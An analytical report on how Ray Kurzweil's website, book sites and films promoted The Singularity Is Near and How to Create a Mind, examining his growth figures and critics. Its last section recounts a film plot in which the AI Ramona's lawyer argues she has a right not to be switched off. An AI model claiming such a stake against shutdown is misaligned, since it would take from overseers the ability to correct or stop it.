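# How KurzweilAI.net promoted The Singularity Is Near and How to Create a Mind

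## KurzweilAI.net and the two books

KurzweilAI.net was the website of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who writes about the future of technology. It opened in February 2001 with science news and essays on machine intelligence, and over the following decade it helped promote two of Kurzweil's books. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) argues that humans will merge with their machines within a few decades. *How to Create a Mind* (2012) sets out a theory of how the brain thinks and proposes building machines that work the same way. Much of the site's old content is still online as the Kurzweil Library.

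Kurzweil, born in 1948, became known for machines that recognize patterns. His companies built a machine that scanned print and read it aloud for blind users, software that could read almost any typeface, and one of the first commercial large-vocabulary speech-recognition programs. He had also written two books on artificial intelligence, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and held the US National Medal of Technology, so the new site could draw on an existing audience.

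### The site and its staff

Kurzweil unveiled the site on 22 February 2001 at TED11, a conference in Monterey, California. The press release, *KurzweilAI.Net Showcases Leading Visionaries, Features Ramona* (2001), lists him as chief executive and editor-in-chief. The site belonged to Kurzweil AI Network, Inc., a subsidiary of his research and development company, Kurzweil Technologies. Its intended readers were "the educated lay public". Its hostess, Ramona, was an animated woman who answered typed questions aloud and could explain several hundred topics. Kurzweil expected characters like her to take orders and find information for people "over the next several years".

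The release's headline is about Ramona, but the text also describes the Singularity as a major focus of the site and mentions a précis of *The Singularity Is Near* that was already online. Promotion of the book therefore began the day the site opened, four and a half years before the book was published.

The news first reached people already interested in the subject. Bryan Hall posted a notice with the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, using largely the same words as the release. On 24 February, J. R. Molloy (2001) pasted the précis into a thread about "Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page" on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about radical technological change. He explained that "you never know when these things might disappear from the Net."

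Most of what the site published was news. In a notice looking back on the first year, KurzweilAI (2002) counted 724 stories, or about two a day, on computing, brain research, biology and nanotechnology. The selection was meant to support the central claim of the book Kurzweil was then writing. The notice presents the best stories as documentation of that claim, "continued exponential growth" in computing and related fields. A reader of the news would therefore have met the argument of the précis without opening it.

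Amara D. Angelica edited both KurzweilAI.net and its daily email newsletter. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page, *Amara Angelica*, she was also editor and chief researcher of *The Singularity Is Near*. Other people also worked on both the site and the book. In the book's acknowledgments, Kurzweil (2005) thanks a KurzweilAI.net team of fifteen for "substantial research support", and seven of them are also among the sixteen researchers he lists for the book.

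By the time of the second book the site had grown into something like a magazine. A copy of its home page from December 2012, *Breaking news* (2012), lists fifteen news items and fifteen blog posts. Angelica wrote or co-wrote six of the posts. Others came from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the novelist David Brin and the futurist John Smart, and in a feature called "Ask Ray" Kurzweil answered readers' letters. *How to Create a Mind* had been out for five weeks, yet not one of the thirty headlines names it. The book comes up in a letter to "Ask Ray", from a man looking forward to getting it. A banner or an advertisement could have stood beside the headlines without leaving a trace in them, so this is weak evidence about how hard the site pushed the book. It is better evidence about the daily content, most of which had nothing to do with selling books. (Kurzweil himself does make the news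 list, for joining Google as a director of engineering.)

### What the books argue

Viking, an imprint of Penguin, published *The Singularity Is Near* in September 2005. The title refers to a future period in which technological change will be so fast and so deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed" (quoted in Penguin Group's press release, *The Singularity Is Near*, 2005). Kurzweil places it around 2045. He expects people to merge with their technology by then, so that most intelligence will no longer be biological, and the same technologies to reverse aging and disease. The book first presents a theory of why technology speeds up, then discusses the hardware and software needed to match a human brain, and then the effects on bodies, work, war and the universe. Late chapters deal with the dangers and with Kurzweil's critics.

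*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), the essay that best explains the idea, traces the word "singularity" to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s and to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who in 1993 described an approaching event brought on by entities more intelligent than people. Kurzweil defines the word more dramatically in the essay than in the book, as change so rapid that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". He adds that the rupture is a matter of perspective, because the growth rates stay finite and the curve only looks vertical to people with today's brains.

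Kurzweil explains the shape of the curve with his law of accelerating returns. He argues that an evolutionary process uses the products of each stage to build the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Better tools speed up progress, so its rate grows exponentially. He also argues that as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself starts to rise. When a particular method reaches its limits, Kurzweil expects a different one to take over, as happened in computing with electromechanical calculators, then relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century by speed per unit of cost and found that this measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he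 wrote.

This is the source of the most repeated number in the body of work, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001, rather than 100. The book kept the figure, and MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) highlights it in a short notice of the book. The figure rests on Kurzweil's estimate that the pace of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the pace of 2001, and each later decade at twice the pace of the one before, the first ten years yield 20 years of progress, the next ten 40, the next ten 80, and all ten decades together 20,460. The same sum gives his other well-known figure, a century of progress in 25 years (20, plus 40, plus half of 80). If the pace climbs smoothly instead of in steps, the total for the century is nearer 15,000, which is still the same order of magnitude.

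*How to Create a Mind*, which Viking published on 13 November 2012, is narrower in scope than *The Singularity Is Near*. The fourth chapter of the earlier book dealt with reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out its principles of operation well enough to reproduce them in a machine. The later book gives Kurzweil's account of those principles, which he calls the pattern recognition theory of mind. The theory concerns the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, which handles perception, language and abstract thought. According to the *Book Summary* page on the book's website, Kurzweil describes the neocortex as "a self-organizing hierarchical system of pattern recognizers". Recognizers at the bottom pick out simple things such as the strokes of a letter, and higher ones combine strokes into letters, letters into words, and so on up to ideas. "Self-organizing" means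 that the brain builds this hierarchy by learning.

Kurzweil estimates that a human neocortex has about 300 million recognizers. According to Kirkus Reviews (2012), he suggests that a synthetic extension of the brain might have a billion, or a trillion. He had argued in *The Singularity Is Near* that exponential growth would supply the computing power for machines more intelligent than people, and *How to Create a Mind* adds a design for them based on the neocortex.

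### Who did the promoting

Viking promoted both books in the usual ways. Its 2005 press release for *The Singularity Is Near* names a Penguin publicist, Holly Watson, as the contact for interviews and a colleague as the contact for review copies, and lists the cities where reporters could meet Kurzweil that autumn. Seven years later, Viking offered *How to Create a Mind* through NetGalley (2012), a service that gives reviewers electronic copies, and let the Boston radio station WBUR (2012) reprint an extract to accompany an interview and a talk at a local theatre.

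Each book also had its own website, singularity.com for the first and howtocreateamind.com for the second. These sites promoted the books with a summary, endorsements and free extracts. KurzweilAI.net brought people back every day, which neither book site could do. The three sites and the publisher sent readers to one another. The 2005 press release ends by directing people to Penguin.com, Singularity.com and KurzweilAI.net, and the home page of the second book's site, *About The Author*, has a sign-up for the KurzweilAI newsletter above an offer of a book T-shirt for $14.95.

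Some of the promotion happened outside Kurzweil's sites and his publisher. On 30 August 2005, Tyler Emerson (2005) sent another mailing list a message, *Ray Kurzweil's The Singularity Is Near*, offering an advance signed copy to anyone who gave $200 or more to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The offer was "in partnership with Ray Kurzweil", so Kurzweil was using the book to raise money for an allied organization, which also found him early readers.

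These texts come from different sources but are less independent than they look. Viking's press release credits Kurzweil with "a twenty-year track record of accurate predictions", and Emerson used almost the same phrase in his appeal to donors. By 2012 the second book's site had changed the figure to thirty years, although only seven years had passed. Descriptions of Kurzweil from this period are likely to repeat the same few sentences, and these repetitions should not count as separate opinions.

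### What is still online, and how to date it

KurzweilAI.net's present successor is a group of linked sites. The Kurzweil Library's *about + contact* (2025) lists five collections, including one each for Kurzweil's books, his writings, and his press and appearances, and names him as publisher. Three people from the 2005 acknowledgments are still on the staff: Sarah Black as library editor, Nanda Barker-Hook in communications and Ken Linde as a web technician. The page describes Ramona in the past tense.

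The collections have separate web addresses, so a search of one will miss what is in the others. The site's name has also varied. The Forge, an Australian defence website, calls it "Kurzweil Network". Both book sites still have pages online. Outsiders hold copies of other material, including a mirror of the early articles, the December 2012 home page on a University of Innsbruck server, and the text of the précis in the Extropians' list archive, where Molloy's precaution has proved useful.

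Sources give different dates for *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. The writings collection now lists the essay under "January 1, 2025". The Library's "about" page has the same date, which suggests that it records a later reorganization rather than when either text was written. A label lower down dates the essay to January 2001, a month before the site's launch. The most precise date, and the one to cite, is 7 March 2001. It comes from an academic publisher that reprinted the essay in a 2004 volume on Alan Turing and added a note that the complete article first appeared on KurzweilAI.net that day.

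The labels can be wrong. In the same essay, Kurzweil discusses "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a *Wired* article in which the computer scientist Bill Joy urged researchers to give up certain dangerous technologies. The label beside it dates Joy's article to August 2004, three years after the essay itself. *Wired* published the article in April 2000, and the launch release of February 2001 already describes the debate as having started "last year".

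A talk that Kurzweil gave in 2002 appears twice on the same website, under different titles and dates. One copy, *The future of accelerating intelligence*, is dated 1 August 2023, with 26 March 2002 below. The other, *Accelerating Intelligence*, has only the 2002 date. A researcher who trusted the headings would record two talks, twenty-one years apart. Other pages are dated clearly. *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* (Kurzweil, 1992) has both the month when the column was first printed and the day in August 2001 when it was posted on KurzweilAI.net. It is sensible to read past the heading for an older date and then confirm it with a source outside the Library.

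Even pages that nobody has moved contain small discrepancies. Viking's press release gives 26 September 2005 as the on-sale date for *The Singularity Is Near*, but 22 September is the safer date. It appears in *About the Book*, on the book's own site, and on Penguin Random House's current catalogue page, *The Singularity Is Near*, and Emerson gave it to his donors three weeks ahead.

Even with correct dates, the effect of the promotion would be unknown. The surviving pages contain no sales figures, visitor counts or newsletter subscriber numbers. The staff posted 724 stories in 2001, but that count doesn't show how many people read them. The closest thing to a sales figure is the phrase "*New York Times* best-selling author" on the second book's site, which gives no week, rank or number of copies. Kurzweil's own staff also chose most of what remains, so the absence of a hostile review or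 a failed campaign from the Library is not evidence that there were none.

Claims about reception call for the same caution. Before *How to Create a Mind* came out, its website said it was sure to become "one of the most widely discussed and debated science books in many years". The notice for the paperback, now in the Library's press collection, repeats that prediction nearly word for word as fact, saying the book was "one of the most widely discussed and debated science books of 2012".

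## What Kurzweil published online to introduce the books

Kurzweil began introducing *The Singularity Is Near* to readers years before he finished it. The précis posted on KurzweilAI.net in early 2001 already had the book's main argument, most of its numbers and at least one of its jokes. He published much less for *How to Create a Mind*, mainly on the book's own site and around the time it went on sale.

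### The forty trillion dollars

In the copy that Molloy saved, Kurzweil opens the précis by telling readers that they "will get $40 trillion just by reading this précis" and understanding it, and advises them to read that sentence carefully. Many pages later, he argues that investors price shares as if the economy will keep growing at its present rate, and that shares would be worth three times as much if investors grasped that growth itself speeds up. The stock market then stood at about $20 trillion, so tripling it would create another $40 trillion. He meant the "you" in his offer as a plural. In an exchange with an imaginary reader, he admits that everyone would have to agree with the précis as well as understand it, and that he doesn't really expect this.

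Kurzweil's joke included a forecast that his view would win people over gradually, giving "a strong continuing updraft for the market" over the next several years, and that the shares of internet companies were likely to recover strongly. By 2005 he had changed his mind about the shares, though not about the economy. In the book's first chapter, he writes that internet use grew smoothly through boom and bust, but that share prices between 1997 and 2000 rose far more than exponential growth could justify. He kept the joke with a larger sum, and the table of contents he put on singularity.com lists a section titled "Get Eighty Trillion Dollars—Limited Time Only". That figure would fit the same tripling of a $40 trillion market.

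*The Law of Accelerating Returns* followed on 7 March 2001, two weeks after the site's launch. Kurzweil opens it with the same offer as the précis, changing only "précis" to "essay", then repeats the definitions, the story about grains of rice on a chessboard and the 49 computers in the same order and mostly the same words. The essay is therefore not independent support for a claim in the précis.

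These two texts had to take the place of the book for longer than planned. *Kurzweil's law* (2001), a profile from that November, said the book would come out "next year", but it took nearly four years.

### Twenty thousand years of progress

The boldest claim in the précis is that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress. That figure depends on the pace of progress doubling every decade, and on counting each whole decade at the pace reached by its end.

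That method overstates the total, since the pace is lower for most of the decade. Assuming smooth growth is fairer and gives a total of (10 / ln 2) × (1,024 − 1). The table compares both methods with two others, and also applies each one backwards through the twentieth century.

| Assumption | 21st century, in years at the pace of 2000 | 20th century, same unit | Calendar years needed for the next "century" of progress |
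|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 years, closing pace | 20,460 | 20 | 25 |
| Doubles every 10 years, smooth growth | 14,759 | 14 | 30 |
| Doubles every 10 years, opening pace | 10,230 | 10 | 34 |
| Doubles every 20 years, closing pace | 1,240 | 39 | 35 |

The total depends much more on the ten-year doubling time than on the method of counting, which changes it by a factor of two at most. Lengthening the doubling time to twenty years cuts the total by a factor of sixteen.

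The table also explains a small revision between the précis and the book. The précis equated the twentieth century's change to "about 25 years" at the pace of 2000 and predicted "almost a thousand times" as much change in the twenty-first. The book gives twenty years and about a thousand times. The closing-pace sum is twenty years, and ten doublings make each century's change 1,024 times that of the century before, so the book's figures agree with each other better than the précis's did.

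Kurzweil had measurements for computers, whose speed per dollar was by his count doubling every year, but progress in general is harder to measure because it has no unit. His evidence for the ten years is a set of charts in the first chapter of the book. They show milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, plotting the time from each event to the next against how long ago it happened. With both scales logarithmic, the points fall near a straight line. Readers could object that he chose the events to fit, so he added fifteen lists, most of them drawn up by others, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan, and the points still fell near a line.

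That deals with the suspicion that Kurzweil picked the events himself, but not with the possibility that everyone who draws up such a list remembers recent events better than remote ones. Even taken at face value, a straight line of this kind means the gap between milestones is roughly proportional to how long ago they happened. That is acceleration, but not a doubling of the pace every ten years. For the ten-year figure, he refers readers to "my models" and to his second chapter.

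As early as 2002, CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, converted Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress into a growth rate of 7% a year. At that rate, the decade from 1992 to 2002 would have brought as much progress as the previous million years, so the post concluded that Kurzweil "must be wildly wrong". Kurzweil has an answer for the million years, since he believes that the acceleration has itself accelerated. Progress would then have doubled more slowly in the past, and more of the total would have happened then. This answer helps less with recent history. If the whole twentieth century was worth 20 or 25 years at the pace of 2000, the 1990s alone account for between seven and ten of them, which is a lot to claim for a decade that came after antibiotics, jet aircraft and the transistor.

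A contributor to a discussion on Econlib (2005), an economics website, put the claim in a form that statisticians could test. If productivity grew 3.5% a year in the decade to 2005, it should grow 7% a year in the next decade and 14% in the one ending in 2025. This is not a caricature. Kurzweil writes in the précis that the economy's underlying growth rate will keep doubling roughly every decade. (American productivity growth never came near those figures.)

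The historian Michael Bess criticizes a different passage in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books. Kurzweil had written that people would make another twenty years' worth of progress in fourteen years, and then the same again in seven. Bess continues the series and finds that it "quickly veers into the absurd". If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But a steady ten-year doubling doesn't require the intervals to keep halving. With smooth growth, they are about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and they shrink more and more slowly. Bess's objection therefore applies to Kurzweil's round numbers but not to his assumption of steady doubling, which still has no evidence of its own.

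### How the dates follow from the curve

Kurzweil bases his forecasts for machine intelligence on a separate estimate of the human brain's computing power. In the précis, he assumes 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections that each perform 200 calculations per second (cps), for a total of 2 × 10^16 cps. He then asks when $1,000 will buy that much computing.

For the answer he needs a curve, and he explains its shape with a short model, which he set out in the précis and tidied up in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because engineers design computers with computers. Together these give ordinary exponential growth. He then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing,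 which also grow exponentially:

dW/dt = c × N × V, with N = a × e^(bt)

The exponent itself now grows exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. He also tries a model with stronger feedback, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square. In that model, knowledge becomes infinite on a specific date, which is a mathematical singularity. He rejects the model because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

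The curve he matches to twentieth-century machines gives the cps that $1,000 buys in any year:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil projects that computing power equal to one human brain will cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037, and that computing power equal to all human brains will cost $1,000 around 2049.

The appendix gives the same three dates as the précis, although by then Kurzweil had halved his estimate of the brain's computing capacity to 10^16 cps. Under his formula, halving the estimate brings each date forward by less than a year. Kurzweil uses this insensitivity in the précis to answer the physicist Roger Penrose, who suspected that structures inside neurons perform quantum computations. He notes that a brain a thousand times more complex would delay the dates by only about nine years, and one a billion times more complex by about 24. This is a good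 reply to Penrose, but it also means that the hardware dates depend very little on the brain's complexity and almost entirely on the curve continuing.

The year 2045 comes from the book's third chapter. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the reasoning on its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second (cps), and the trillion dollars spent on computers each year would add at least 10^26 cps, as much as all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, a single $1,000 machine would match that total (the appendix gives 2049). Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date. Penguin advertises his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, with the predictions that AI will surpass human level by the end of the 2020s and that the Singularity will occur by 2045.

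### The excerpts and the *Futurist* article

When *The Singularity Is Near* came out, Kurzweil offered the prologue, the first and ninth chapters, the epilogue, the appendix, the endnotes and the index as free downloads on singularity.com. The files are Viking's typeset pages, with a production stamp of 7 July 2005, so they are a better source for quotations than any web version.

The selection suits a newcomer. The prologue covers Kurzweil's childhood, the Tom Swift Jr. adventure stories and the computers he tinkered with as a teenager. In the first chapter, he divides the history of the universe into six epochs, from physics and chemistry through DNA, brains and technology to the merger of people with their machines and then a universe full of intelligence. He also predicts supercomputers with enough power for human intelligence by 2010, personal computers with that power by 2020, adequate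 software models by the mid-2020s, and by the end of the 2020s a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a computer must convince people in conversation that it is human. The chapter closes with an invented argument between a woman from 2004, a machine from 2048, Charles Darwin and Ned Ludd about whether anyone will still be in charge.

The ninth chapter contains Kurzweil's replies to critics. Only the printed book included the chapters in between, which cover the case for the ten-year doubling, the brain estimates, the reverse-engineering and most of the discussion of dangers. Visitors to the book site could therefore read the conclusions and the rebuttals but not most of the argument. The 2001 essay on KurzweilAI.net supplied some of what was missing.

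Early in 2006 Kurzweil condensed *The Singularity Is Near* into an article for The Futurist, *Reinventing humanity* (2006), which drew published replies from five other writers. The article is organized around three overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, by which he mainly means AI. He argues that strong AI, meaning machines that out-think people, could solve the remaining design problems of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could supply the hardware for strong AI and tiny robots to scan the brain from inside. He expects nanotechnology to come first, around 2025, followed by strong AI in 2029.

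Kurzweil's tone in *The Futurist* is rosier than in the book. In the book's first chapter he calls the Singularity "neither utopian nor dystopian". In *The Futurist* he promises an end to illness, hunger and poverty in the opening paragraphs, and adds that "pollution will vanish". But he also writes that while nanotechnology can perhaps be managed, "superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled".

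### The self interview

The main online introduction to *How to Create a Mind* is a "self interview" on the book's site, in which Kurzweil writes both the questions and the answers. It gives the fullest free account of his theory of the neocortex.

Kurzweil starts with the anatomy of the neocortex, a thin layer about as thick as a dozen sheets of paper, folded until it makes up 80 percent of the brain's mass. It looks much the same everywhere, and one part can take over the work of another. In people born blind, for instance, an area that normally detects edges and shading helps to process language. Kurzweil concludes that the whole neocortex uses one method, that of the 300 million pattern recognizers he describes. The highest-level recognizers respond to irony or beauty. No recognizer is ever certain, and they pass probabilities to one another.

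Kurzweil says the mathematics closely resembles hierarchical hidden Markov models, a speech recognition technique he helped pioneer, but he doesn't explain the technique there. A Markov model describes something that moves from state to state, where the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. In a hidden Markov model, an observer can't see the states, only the signals they tend to produce. With speech, the states are the sounds a speaker intends and the signals are the noises that reach the microphone. The program works out which sequence of intended sounds most probably produced the noise. In a hierarchical model, a state can contain a smaller model, so a sentence moves from word to word while each word moves from sound to sound. When a sound is unclear, the program can use the likely word to help identify it. Kurzweil thinks the neocortex resolves ambiguity in much the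 same way.

The blind subjects are decent evidence that different brain regions share a method. They don't show that the method is this one, and Kurzweil, who noticed the resemblance, had spent decades building the technique. He notes that most such programs had fairly fixed connections, whereas the brain builds its own hierarchy. He lists this as one of three reasons why AI had not yet caught up with people. The others are that hardware was too weak and that even a perfect artificial neocortex would need an education.

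His estimate of the brain's speed had fallen again, to 10^14 cps, with about 20 billion bytes of memory. He points out that the earlier book had a range of 10^14 to 10^16. But the appendix and the *Futurist* article both used the top of that range, and the interview uses the bottom. On the 2005 curve, the change brings the $1,000 brain forward from 2023 to about 2017, in line with his remark that personal computers would get there well before 2020. His date for human-level AI stayed at 2029 regardless, since by now he was waiting for software. (Anyone copying these figures should know that the page has lost its superscripts and prints 10^14 as "1014". The words "a hundred trillion" beside it give the right value.)

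To show that software improves too, Kurzweil cites a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, making it 43 million times faster. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The example is striking, but it is a single benchmark in a field where progress is unusually easy to measure.

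### What changed between 2001 and 2012

Kurzweil argued mostly from curves in 2001, but by 2012 he could point to IBM's Watson, which had beaten the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and to Google's self-driving cars. He also gave less away, offering only the introduction as a download on the second book's site, as its *How to Create a Mind* summary page shows. His new job at Google, which KurzweilAI.net reported in December 2012, gave him another credential, and the notice for the paperback of *How to Create a Mind* included it in his introduction the following August.

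The discussion of danger shrank the most. In the précis, Kurzweil worries at length about engineered germs, microscopic robots that copy themselves without limit, and others that could spy on people from inside their brains. He proposes specific restraints, such as machines that can replicate only with instructions from a secure central server, and takes some comfort from how well defenses against computer viruses had kept up. In the self interview, he asks himself what to do about a hostile AI that is smarter than you and answers, "Get an even smarter AI to protect you." The imaginary interviewer takes this as the joke it is, but Kurzweil offers no other remedy. The answer is also hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2006, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, nobody can control one meant to protect people.

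The praise on the home page of *How to Create a Mind* is not fully independent, because four of the eight endorsers had helped with *The Singularity Is Near*. Dean Kamen, Tomaso Poggio and Martine Rothblatt had checked its science before publication, according to its acknowledgments, and Marvin Minsky had contributed to its dialogues.

Kurzweil's own texts are excellent evidence of what he claimed and when, if the wording is his. The Library's page for the first book's fifteenth anniversary (Kurzweil 2020, *celebrating*) includes a passage in quotation marks that describes "a merger of our bodies + minds with our technology", but the typeset first chapter words the same thought differently. The essays on that page are also older than they look. In one, Kurzweil gives his age as 53, which dates it to 2001 or early 2002. He equates the twentieth century to 25 years of progress in that essay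 and to 20 in the next. The page also has the only sales figure in the surviving material, 255,000 copies of *The Singularity Is Near* in 17 languages. The figure comes from Kurzweil's own staff and is a single total for fifteen years, so it can't show how many buyers had read the précis first.

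## The films Transcendent Man and The Singularity Is Near

*The Singularity Is Near* led to two films. *Transcendent Man* (2009) is a documentary about Kurzweil by first-time director Barry Ptolemy. *The Singularity Is Near: A True Story About the Future* (2010) is Kurzweil's own film of the book, and alternates between interviews and a science-fiction story.

| | *Transcendent Man* | *The Singularity Is Near* |
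|---|---|---|
| Director | Barry Ptolemy | Anthony Waller, with Kurzweil as co-director |
| Kurzweil's part | Subject | Writer, co-producer, interviewer, and actor (as himself) |
| Length | 95 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Official premiere | Tribeca, New York, April 2009 | Breckenridge, Colorado, 12 June 2010 |
| Event at the Time & Life Building, New York | 3 February 2011 | 24 June 2010 |
| General release | March 2011 (digital), May 2011 (DVD) | July 2012 |

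### Two years with Kurzweil

*Transcendent Man* began in 2006, when Barry and Felicia Ptolemy read *The Singularity Is Near* and asked Kurzweil if they could make a film about its ideas. In *Transcending the Status Quo with Transcendent Man*, Felicia Ptolemy says he agreed to a film about his life and licensed the book to them. They followed him for two years through more than 25 cities and interviewed over 70 other people. She says he had no creative input and first saw the film two weeks before its premiere, when it was too late to make changes.

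In *Transcendent Man*, a caller to a broadcast labels Kurzweil a crackpot, and the camera stays on his sad face. *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, John Rennie's review in *Scientific American*, reports that an audience member at the New York screening asked Kurzweil why the word hurt. "The film didn't show my actual reaction," he replied, while the director, Ptolemy, who was also on stage, made no comment. Kurzweil would probably have cut that shot if he had controlled the editing. Ptolemy was still an admirer. *TRANSCENDENT MAN, Film Heralding the Coming Singularity, Launches February 2011*, the Business Wire announcement of the release, quotes him calling *The Singularity Is Near* "the most profound book I had ever read".

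After a Tribeca screening, Kurzweil faced AI experts in the audience who thought machines might turn on people. Daniel Lyons described the scene in a *Newsweek* profile, *I, Robot* (2009), which the Kurzweil Library reprints in its press collection. He wrote that Kurzweil dodged pointed questions, smiled, and was "100 percent sure that he is going to live forever". The Library also prints Kurzweil's angry letter to the magazine. Kurzweil had told Lyons he had a good chance of living long enough for life-extending technology but could get an incurable disease tomorrow, and he points out in the letter that he says so near the end of the film, which Lyons had watched.

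### The doubters in *Transcendent Man*

Several critics appear in the documentary. Neil Gershenfeld, who directs a research center at MIT, remarks that Kurzweil starts from steps and rules of extrapolation that everyone accepts and reaches conclusions that nobody accepts, because "they just seem crazy". Gershenfeld describes the disagreement well but doesn't settle it. If the steps and rules are sound, the conclusions should stand however odd they seem, and he doesn't identify a faulty step or rule in this remark.

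Skepticblog's *The Immortalist* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly on Kurzweil's hope of bringing back his dead father. Kelly objects that the precursors of the necessary technologies "simply are not here". He accepts the exponential curves but argues that faster computers don't by themselves supply an ability that nobody has begun to develop.

The other critics are easier to dismiss, so Kurzweil comes across as more sensible than they do, even though the film gives critics plenty of time on screen. Chuck Missler, a Christian radio host, expects Armageddon within this generation, and William Hurlbut of Stanford says that "death is conquered spiritually". David Cowan, a venture capitalist who reviewed the film for MIT Technology Review, wrote that Hurlbut and a computer scientist at first seem more grounded than Kurzweil. Then the computer scientist predicts a world war over the rights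 of robots, Hurlbut explains that he objects as a Christian, and, according to Cowan, viewers start to wonder "who the madman here really was". (Cowan calls the computer scientist a Frenchman, but he is almost certainly the Australian Hugo de Garis, whom the press release lists among the interviewees.)

KurzweilAI.net ran an excerpt from Cowan's piece, which is not an independent review. Cowan writes that he attended "at Ethan Kurzweil's kind invitation", but he doesn't explain that Ethan is Ray Kurzweil's son or that he and Ethan worked at the same investment firm. He also praises a 1970s forecast that a computer would be the world's best chess player in 1995 as "highly accurate". According to Lyons, Kurzweil predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, two years after the date Cowan gives.

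### What the reviewers made of it

Rennie found the documentary clever and entertaining but "too starstruck and reverent toward Kurzweil for its own good", mainly because nobody in it argues with Kurzweil directly, so viewers can't tell who has the better case. He then lists claims that deserved a challenge. Kurzweil says that biological evolution speeds up exponentially as technology does, which many biologists reject. He expects people to upload their minds to computers but doesn't engage with neuroscientists' objections. He takes supplements to "reprogram" his biochemistry based on what Rennie considers a selective reading of the research, and he treats genes as software without discussing where the comparison fails. Rennie discloses that he had already published his own, less favorable assessment of Kurzweil's predictions, but his list is the most useful part of any of the reviews because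 readers can check each item.

In *Transcendent Man*, a trade review for librarians, Cassady highly recommends the film and credits it with "a wide spectrum of opinion". That is compatible with Rennie's complaint, since a film can include many opinions without setting them against each other. In *Film review*, published in *Variety*, Barker (2009) called the documentary well made and insightful but wished it weren't "so transparently on his side". He also expected it to raise Kurzweil's speaking fees, which Lyons put at $30,000 a speech for 70 speeches a year.

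Michael Shermer, a professional skeptic, objects on grounds of probability. In *The Immortalist* (Shermer, 2011), a review first printed in *Science*, he warns against any prophet who places the biggest event in history within his own lifetime. People tend to think their generation is special, but the Copernican principle implies that it probably isn't. This is a fair reason for initial suspicion, given how many such prophecies have failed. But the same argument would count equally against a correct prediction of something unprecedented, and it doesn't address Kurzweil's measurements of computing power. Shermer also gives Kurzweil's date for the Singularity as 2029 instead of 2045.

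Shermer and Rennie were both struck by how much of the film is about grief. Kurzweil's father, Fredric, a composer, died of heart disease at 58. Kurzweil keeps his father's papers in storage and hopes future technology will combine them with DNA from the grave and other people's memories to make a replica of him. To Shermer, Kurzweil seems more intent on resurrecting his father than on rescuing humanity. Rennie wanted the film to address whether the loss explains Kurzweil's confidence that the Singularity will arrive in time for him. That is a reasonable question, and the documentary adds to the book's case mainly by making readers care about the answer. The answer doesn't affect whether his dates are right, because people can have good evidence for something they hope for.

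### Ramona on trial

In Kurzweil's film *The Singularity Is Near*, the television actress Pauley Perrette plays the heroine, a superintelligent program named Ramona, and Kurzweil plays her creator. According to Lyons, Kurzweil first gave the name Ramona to a character in a puppet show when he was eight, and in 2001 he gave it to the animated hostess of KurzweilAI.net.

Moria, a website that reviews fantastic cinema, outlines the plot. People in online virtual worlds reject Ramona, so she creates a companion for herself. She notices what seems to be an attack by nanobots, or microscopic robots, and tries to defeat it, whereupon Homeland Security arrests her. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz argues in court that she is a sentient being with a right not to be switched off. To prove it she has to pass for human in a Turing test, and the self-help speaker Tony Robbins coaches her. (Dershowitz and Robbins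 play themselves.)

The story follows the book's argument closely. A public library's record of the DVD, *The singularity is near a true story about the future* (2012), lists its chapters. They begin with the law of accelerating returns, then cover virtual reality in 2010, robotics and AI in 2015, nanotechnology and biotechnology. The nanobot attack comes in 2033, followed by the trial, a chapter on "promise and peril", and finally "2045 and beyond". Moria's reviewer says the whole story is set in 2045, but the chapter titles are more reliable. The reviewer also notes that the scenes with Ramona illustrate whatever the interviews are discussing at that point.

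The trial adds a claim about personhood to the forecasts. Kurzweil normally uses the Turing test to date the arrival of human-level intelligence, but here it decides whether Ramona is a person with rights. This requires the further premise that anything that behaves convincingly like a feeling being is one. The film doesn't test that premise, because Kurzweil wrote the lines for the machine, the lawyers and the judge. Casting a human actress as Ramona also makes it easy for the audience to see her as a person.

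The film similarly presents the nanobots as a serious danger and has a well-meaning AI, Ramona, fight them. Kurzweil later suggested that remedy, half jokingly, in his self-interview for *How to Create a Mind*. The hard question is whether such a capable machine would side with people, and in the film Ramona does so from the start because the plot depends on it.

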